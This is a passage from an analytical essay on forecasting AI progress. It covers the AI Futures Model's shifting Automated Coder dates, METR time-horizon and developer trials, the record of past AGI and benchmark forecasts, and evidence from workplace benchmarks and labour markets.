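| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2030 | August 2028 |
| Unlimited | infinitely many | never | September 2029 |

The curves differ by five months for a one-month task and by seventeen for a three-year task. In 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal made this a central objection to the model. If the modeller assumes a curve that reaches infinity, the date depends mostly on the assumed shrinkage and very little on what AI can do today.

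Past data can't settle whether the trend is exponential or superexponential. METR's newer series has only 11 models that were the best available when they came out, and either curve can fit 11 noisy points closely. However, when METR tested a curve that shoots up to infinity against models from 2019 to March 2025, a plain exponential fitted much better. The recent speed-up could be the start of a superexponential or a one-off change to a faster exponential.

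Early results fell short of the fastest projection. In comments on tdo's post, another user pointed out that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes in August. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours by then was plausible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

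The model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland set his own median at 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025 the group replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. The new target was the Automated Coder, the AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The model gets there in four steps:

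1. It projects how much computing power and how many researchers the leading company will have.
2. It combines these into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better methods. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computation, effective compute doubles.
3. It links effective compute to METR's time horizon and finds the amount at which the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder.
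4. As AI gets better at coding, it speeds up research, so effective compute grows faster and the date comes closer.

The model's milestones after the Automated Coder are AI that can also choose experiments well, AI that matches top experts at every cognitive task, and superintelligence. How long it takes to reach them is a separate question.

The new model gave later dates than the old one, mainly because it assumed less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The forecasters then adjusted its output by hand. Their medians for the Automated Coder have moved like this:

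| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |

The year 2034, which people still quote as the group's date for superintelligence, comes from press reports in January 2026. The group has since published three updates, all with earlier dates.

AI Futures gave several reasons for the April change. It switched to METR's newer tasks and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

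That last change, which he based on his opinion of one model, removes 1.6 doublings. At his new rate that is about six months, which could be a third of the whole shift in his median. I don't think he was wrong to make it, since he had to choose a threshold and nobody knows the right one. But a reader who sees a date come out of a simulation may not realise how much it depends on his judgement.

Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test influential models of this kind as rigorously as they test climate and economic models, by challenging the main assumptions and comparing predictions with results. AI Futures does some of this itself. It published its parameters, so anyone can rerun the model with different values. It also compares *AI 2027* with actual events, and as of July 2026 progress had run at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

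### From time horizons to speed-up and revenue

By August the group had conceded the main criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They said it wasn't clear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreements about the curve's shape could lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other methods and now give weight to all three.

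Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The number of doublings is

$$\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 4.25,$$

which takes about 21 months and ends in May 2028. The full model adds feedback from automation, so it isn't tied to that exact date.

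This method has a much clearer target than a time horizon does, but nobody is sure of today's value. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 times in a company survey in April 2026. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, while 4 gives September 2027.

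People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, and employees of an AI company may well exaggerate. Kokotajlo answers that a constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the growth rate much, but the exaggeration wasn't constant if staff became more enthusiastic as the models improved. Anthropic's staff had reported a speedup of 1.25 only seven months before they reported 4, and he still settled on a slower doubling time than their answers imply.

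The revenue method fits a curve relating AI ability, as measured by Epoch AI's capabilities index, to the leading AI developer's annual revenue. So far, that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder milestone. Revenue is easy to measure and reflects qualities that customers pay for beyond benchmark scores. But it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers, which have little to do with whether AI can replace an engineer.

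Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date. The agreement is weaker support for that date than it sounds, because he chose the inputs to all three. The group acknowledged that it might have unintentionally picked inputs that fit what it already believed, although it mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing them.

The August update also clarified that the dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival after a deliberate slowdown wouldn't prove the model wrong.

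### The November 2026 update

In November the group's dates moved sharply. After spending time inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

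The post focused on a later milestone than the Automated Coder: the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. Now every author expected it in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. In January, even Kokotajlo's median date for that had been the end of 2030.

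| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Speed-up that staff report, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least trust. The authors got it by running a model in which November's result was very unlikely and keeping the few runs that matched it. Those runs have unusual inputs, and the real explanation for the result may be something the model leaves out. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions. They got later dates when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

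All these methods rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, most of which outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it will soon reach such a threshold.

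Still, METR had no product to sell and saw evidence that few outsiders have seen. If its estimate is roughly right, the August forecasts were too late. But a single estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3 is weak grounds for shifting a forecast by several years, and if the true value is 1.3, most of the surprise disappears. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

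## How past forecasts of AI progress have scored

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers gave dates for human-level AI that passed long ago, and the famous ones were far too early. Since 2022, forecasters have also predicted smaller steps, such as AI's scores on particular tests, and most of those forecasts gave dates that were too late.

### The first AGI dates

Herbert Simon, who helped create the Logic Theorist, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". That is close to the demanding definition of HLMI, with a deadline of 1985. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true in 1997, almost thirty years late.

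Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, made the shortest-range forecast. *Life* magazine quoted him in November 1970 as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, by 1978 at the latest. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also asked other researchers about the date, and many thought it somewhat optimistic and suggested fifteen years.

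The statistician I. J. Good was more careful than Simon, who did not hedge his forecast. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good called it "more probable than not" that within the twentieth century someone would build a machine far more intelligent than any person, and he expected such a machine to design still better ones. He was wrong, but a forecaster who says "more probable than not" should be wrong fairly often.

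People quote these three because they were famous and wrong. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists working in or near the field. Their median estimate for adult human-level intelligence was about fifty years away, or around 2022, a much better guess than Simon's or Minsky's.

### Armstrong and Sotala's database

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. The organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had commissioned the collection. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these dates to a single year, even when the original was a range or a vague remark, and counted the years between the prediction and that date.

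More than a third of the predictions put AGI 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no good evidence for it. They concluded that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts', and that current predictions looked the same as ones that had already failed.

The finding about experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. They therefore counted an AI researcher who argued from a model as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, but people still cite the original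 result.

The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, but it comes from public statements, which people who expect AGI soon have more reason to make. AI Impacts compared the statements with surveys and estimated that this effect makes the median date less than a decade earlier. The cluster also includes forecasts whose dates haven't passed. For example, a forecast made in 2010 that AGI was twenty years away can't be proved wrong until 2030.

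Even so, if people in 1975 and 2010 both predicted human-level AI in twenty years, their forecasts probably had little to do with the state of AI. Twenty years is soon enough to interest people and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to the prediction.

### Forecasts that have come due since 2022

Recent forecasters have mostly avoided that problem by making predictions that can be tested within a few years. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted the best AI scores by mid-2025 on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The Forecasting Research Institute later checked how much probability they had assigned to the scores AI actually reached.

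| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, sooner than the superforecasters had expected. They had been too optimistic about how fast green hydrogen would get cheaper, so their error on AI didn't come from expecting all technology to move slowly. ChatGPT was released only after the tournament ended, which partly excuses that error.

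Forecasters in 2025 also predicted slower progress than occurred, though they didn't have the same excuse. In October 2026 Todd compared a set of recent forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panelist, with what happened. The table adds the time-horizon forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from that panel in spring 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
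| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) at end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon at end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at end of 2025 | about 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

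Todd had expected more progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel did. He expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it had nearly reached that score by September 2026.

The time-horizon miss is useful because it is possible to work out what the experts were assuming. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. Growing from there to 3.4 hours by the end of December takes

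$$\log_2\frac{3.4}{1.5} \approx 1.2$$

doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. That was the average pace from 2019 to 2025. By spring 2026 the horizon was doubling about every four months, which would have given about 6.4 hours. Todd predicted six.

The experts were partly unlucky, because their starting point went out of date while the survey was still open. One strong model also doesn't prove that the faster trend will last. But their 2030 date for an eight-hour horizon allows three years or more for another 1.2 doublings, so it would be right only if progress slowed drastically.

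Todd blames two mistakes for his own slow forecasts. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. Suppose an AI's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects two more points every six months will expect 8% a year later, but someone who expects the score to keep doubling will expect 16%. (Doubling has to stop as the score approaches 100%, so this only works at the low end.)

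The forecasts of AI's use at work were more accurate than the benchmark forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. Todd's forecast of 12% of work tasks by 2027 could still come true. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

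### The mathematics of 2026

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

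AI solved a second problem on 8 September 2026. The problem was whether a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI proved that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The agents sent each other almost five million messages. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computation cost several million dollars.

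The agents built on an idea from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up. Their method needed an outside force on the fluid, and the force could become too irregular to meet the conditions of the prize problem. AI did the last step, which experts had been unable to do, by making the same kind of stack work with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Forecasters in 2024 had no way to know how close the two mathematicians had come to a solution.

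The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed, followed within eleven weeks. In August, a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had raised the proven share of zeros that obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

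On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), it was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than humans have ever written in the language. There was no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain that they checked four things:

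1. Experts had vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that day, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. A third result showed the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed the three results by how "digested" they were, with the Euler proof first because people can read it and the Riemann proof last.

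AI had more human help with some of these results than with others. Torres (2026) relays a report in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. A sceptic can fairly credit the Riemann proof to an expert and an AI together, but it is hard to say the same of the October results.

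### How surprising was it?

An event that arrives before a forecaster's median date isn't necessarily a bad miss, since half of all events should. The question is how much probability the forecaster gave to its coming so early. Suppose that in December 2024 someone expected to wait 30 years for even odds, with the same chance every year. Their probability for the first 21 months should have been

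$$1 - 2^{-1.75/30} \approx 4\%.$$

LEAP's experts look much better at first. In 2025 their median was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. But spread evenly over fifteen years, that gives

$$1 - 0.4^{1/15} \approx 6\%$$

for the first year. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. All three forecasts treated what happened as a long shot, though none ruled it out.

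Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Todd says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea, and many researchers probably thought the same. Grace and colleagues report that respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least even odds by 2028 to several practical milestones, such as an AI building a payment website from scratch. The respondents seem to have put research mathematics much later because it is so hard for people.

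A very short-range forecast did fine. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and there was none. Metaculus' stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is still open despite the events of 2026. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast, from only 17 people, is December 2035, and some of that delay may be time for journal publication.

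### Company leaders

Todd found that company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. By his estimate, anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well.

Prominent forecasters score much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). As of September 2026, it had settled five forecasts and marked four as misses.

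| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning will outperform radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI will write 90% of code | 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents will join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | AI will be smarter than any human | end of 2025 | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI will win gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2025 | Hit |

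The two assessments are compatible because they treat late predictions differently. The Ledger picks "the loudest public predictions" and grades them as right or wrong, so a claim that comes true three months late gets the same mark as one that never comes true. Todd takes into account how late a prediction was.

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, without making clear whose code he meant. He was plainly wrong about the world as a whole but much closer for companies like his own, because AI companies adopted coding agents early and heavily. Musk's claim covered every human ability, so it can't be read more narrowly in the same way.

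Some of the other verdicts depend on how the Ledger interprets the claim. It marks Hinton wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes his advice to stop training them, but it doesn't show whether AI reads scans better than they do. The "hit" it gives Yudkowsky is generous. In a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano, he gave the gold medal a chance of at least 16% and Christiano gave it less than 8%, so Yudkowsky was closer but didn't predict that it would happen.

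### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made dozens of measurable predictions, which its authors have graded by speed. A pace of 75% means that AI took twelve months to make the progress the scenario predicted for nine. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 65% in February 2026 and revised it to about 75% in July. By August the group's range was 70% to 90%. Todd considers this one of the best records of any forecast he looked at.

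The result depends on the averaging method. In February, combining the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, but counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Revenue was higher than in the scenario: Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's largest AI company in September 2026. Other developments lagged behind the scenario, including a Chinese government push to merge the country's AI projects, which had not happened by the summer.

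In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the calendar from April 2025 gives these dates:

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | spring 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo did this calculation for 65% and got about the same answer, but they also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would make the date later. A bigger problem is that the grades cover only the part of the scenario that has already happened, which is mostly about better benchmarks, more revenue and more useful coding agents. The part that leads to superintelligence depends on AI greatly accelerating its own development, and accurate revenue forecasts are very weak evidence about whether that will happen.

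### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. Their AGI dates may also be too late, but the record is weaker evidence for that than it appears.

One reason is that a forecast that is too low can fail before its deadline, while one that is too high can't. If AI scores 94% in September, for example, a forecast of 32% by December has already failed. Anyone who grades forecasts before their deadlines will therefore find more that were too slow. Todd's own median forecast for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. He thinks this may prove too high, but in October it was too early to count as a miss.

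AGI dates have the opposite bias. No AGI forecast with a clear test has yet come true. Simon's failed in 1985 and Musk's in 2025, when those years passed without AGI. A forecast of 2080 can be proved too late only if AGI arrives before then. So until AGI exists, every AGI forecast that fails will have been too early, regardless of when AGI will actually arrive. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can measure how well a forecaster's AGI probabilities match reality.

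The misses are also correlated. The olympiad medal, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problems all involve hard questions with checkable answers, and companies got much better at training AI on such questions in 2025 and 2026. Someone who failed to foresee that improvement would have missed all four, so together they count as well under four separate mistakes, though more than one.

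People also remember a wrong forecast about a Millennium problem better than one that turned out about right. Researchers surveyed in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, which was too early. At the end of 2024, forecasters expected AI to close most of the gap with the best humans on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, within a year. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) called them "bullish", and by May AI had beaten the median human expert on the tasks METR had tried. Neither case fits the claim that forecasters always underestimate AI progress.

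Forecasters who extended the recent, faster trend did better than those who expected a return to the old one, at least on tasks that a computer can grade. That is a good reason to doubt LEAP's 2030 date for eight-hour software tasks, but a much weaker reason to doubt the panel's 2050 date for AGI, which covers every non-physical occupation. The 2022 tournament doesn't help settle the long-term disagreement either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and how dangerous they expected the long-term future to be.

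## AI at work, and the case for later dates

Most of the forecasts that underestimated AI progress were about problems whose answers a computer can check. The strongest case for later AGI dates begins with the fact that few jobs consist of such problems. AI does far worse at ordinary paid work than at most tests, and the economy has changed less than one would expect from the test scores.

### METR's trials with programmers

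In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers list 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. But the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach points out in a review of the evidence on coding tools.

METR's margin of error for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been tiny. The developers' misjudgement is harder to dismiss, and it is a good reason to distrust any estimate based on asking people how much AI helps them, including the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026.

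METR (2026) published a follow-up in February with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first study, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time. Both margins of error include zero.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the savings, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, though a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably put people off too. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

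A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 23%. If she withholds half of the second group, METR measures

$$\frac{60 \times 5\% + 20 \times 50\%}{80} \approx 16\%.$$

Selection like this could hide much of a speed-up, but it would have to be far more extreme to hide a fourfold one. In March, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for bigger gains within the same data. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. The tools in the trial are now about a year old, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

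### Tests on paid work

METR's trials measured AI as an assistant, while Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI can replace the worker. Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety collected 240 finished projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

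When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The leaderboard does not yet include GPT-6 Astra.

The best AI still fails five projects in six, as sceptics can point out, but its odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold in eight or nine months. Two more rises of that size at the same pace would take the success rate to about 58% and then, around the end of 2027, to about 91%. However, some of the increase came because the testers raised the spending limit per project from $30 to $50 (or $150 for Fable 5) and added a second AI to criticise the first one's work. The $150 limit is not far below what the median client paid a human.

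The failures are often basic. Among the early agents' failed projects, 46% had poor-quality work and 36% were incomplete. In some projects, a house's design changed from one view to the next. More recently, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom with a crude 3D model. The picture came from an image generator and could not have been rendered from the model.

Longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks get harder for AI as they get longer for people, so it can't be used to predict success on this kind of work. We could infer little from a one-month horizon for software about when AI could replace an architect.

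Other tests of office work give very different results. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that AI now nearly always beats professionals on GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations. He also discusses AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work in fields such as product management. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on the work of Epoch AI's own employees. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* covers tax work, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GDP.pdf, a test on professional documents.

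| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Claude Fable 5 | Graders prefer the human's answer less than 5% of the time |
| Epoch AI's own work | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 65% of the marks |
| GDP.pdf | GPT-6 Astra | Meets every criterion on 31% of attempts |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% of projects acceptable |
| DAYJOB (tax) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% of attempts pass |
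| AA-Briefcase | Claude Fable 5 | Completes everything in about 3% of tasks |

Scoring explains some of the spread. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and an AI meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets 90% of the marks on average, but meets all 20 only

$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$$

of the time. An employer who can check and repair the work cares about the first figure, and one who wants to dismiss the person doing the checking cares about the second.

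AI models graded the recent GDPval results. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. It often missed faults that it could have found only by opening the files in professional software, which is one of the things AI is worst at. AI's lead over people on GDPval is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, though Wiblin points out that less than a year earlier, AI graders still preferred the humans' answers.

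The rest of the difference comes from the tasks. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to the content and context of the work. GDPval's tasks are short and clearly specified, so someone has already worked out what to ask for. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even a high score on the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession, because the index's projects are tidier than real work. The index leaves out any project that requires talking to the client.

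Most jobs have no good test of how well AI can do them. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to official lists of what American workers do, and found that only 208 of 923 occupations had any task covered by five or more test questions.

### Revenue, jobs and output

Customers are paying for AI. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026, and Wiblin calculates that it had been growing at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a year. That pace can't be extrapolated for long. Two more months of it would have taken Anthropic's annual rate to nearly $100 billion by July, but that was the combined rate for Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, Anthropic charges more than its models cost to run, so it isn't attracting customers by selling at a loss.

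Revenue doesn't reveal how much human work AI has replaced. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that AI completes METR's software tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. If every dollar of the two companies' $100 billion replaced human labour at that rate, AI would be doing work worth

$$\frac{\$100 \text{ billion}}{0.03} \approx \$3.3 \text{ trillion}$$

a year, or about a tenth of American GDP. Economists would have noticed. Most of the money must be paying for help, experiments, failed attempts and work that nobody would have hired a person to do.

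The American labour market shows no sign of mass replacement by AI. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, Berger (2026) saw mounting evidence that the market's recovery had regained momentum after a pause. By Berger's October update, the data were a little weaker than in September but stronger than in the summer. According to Scripps News' *Remote jobs are booming again. Here's where the openings are* (2026), remote job postings rose 33% in the third quarter, the third quarterly rise in a row. Yet remote jobs ought to be among the first that AI replaces, because a remote worker's whole output passes through a computer.

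Most of those openings are for experienced workers. AI taking over junior work would produce this pattern, but employers also have other reasons to avoid training beginners. Some companies say they are cutting jobs because of AI, and the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) uses such announcements to estimate lost wages. An employer may find it less embarrassing to blame AI than to blame falling sales, so these announcements are weak evidence of what AI can do.

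OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting between kinds of work, with larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. National output has followed much the same pattern as employment, and the forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP by now have been right. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* likewise describes the overall effects on jobs as limited and the evidence on productivity as mixed.

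### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have the best-known explanation for why such capable AI has had so little effect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy over decades, under human control, as electricity and the internet did.

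They separate three steps. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies build applications with them. People and organisations then adopt the applications, and adoption spreads as fast as institutions can change. Electrification took decades to pay off because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved factory owners little. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers.

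Developing applications can be slow too, especially where mistakes could cause serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero program mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars needed two decades, because a car can't learn by crashing a million times. A sepsis-detection tool for hospitals from the software company Epic looked accurate in testing, then missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found.

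Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that test scores exaggerate what AI can do at work. GPT-4 reportedly passed the bar exam with a top score, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, the part of a lawyer's job that suits a language model best. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, makes the same argument in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in *Persuasion*.

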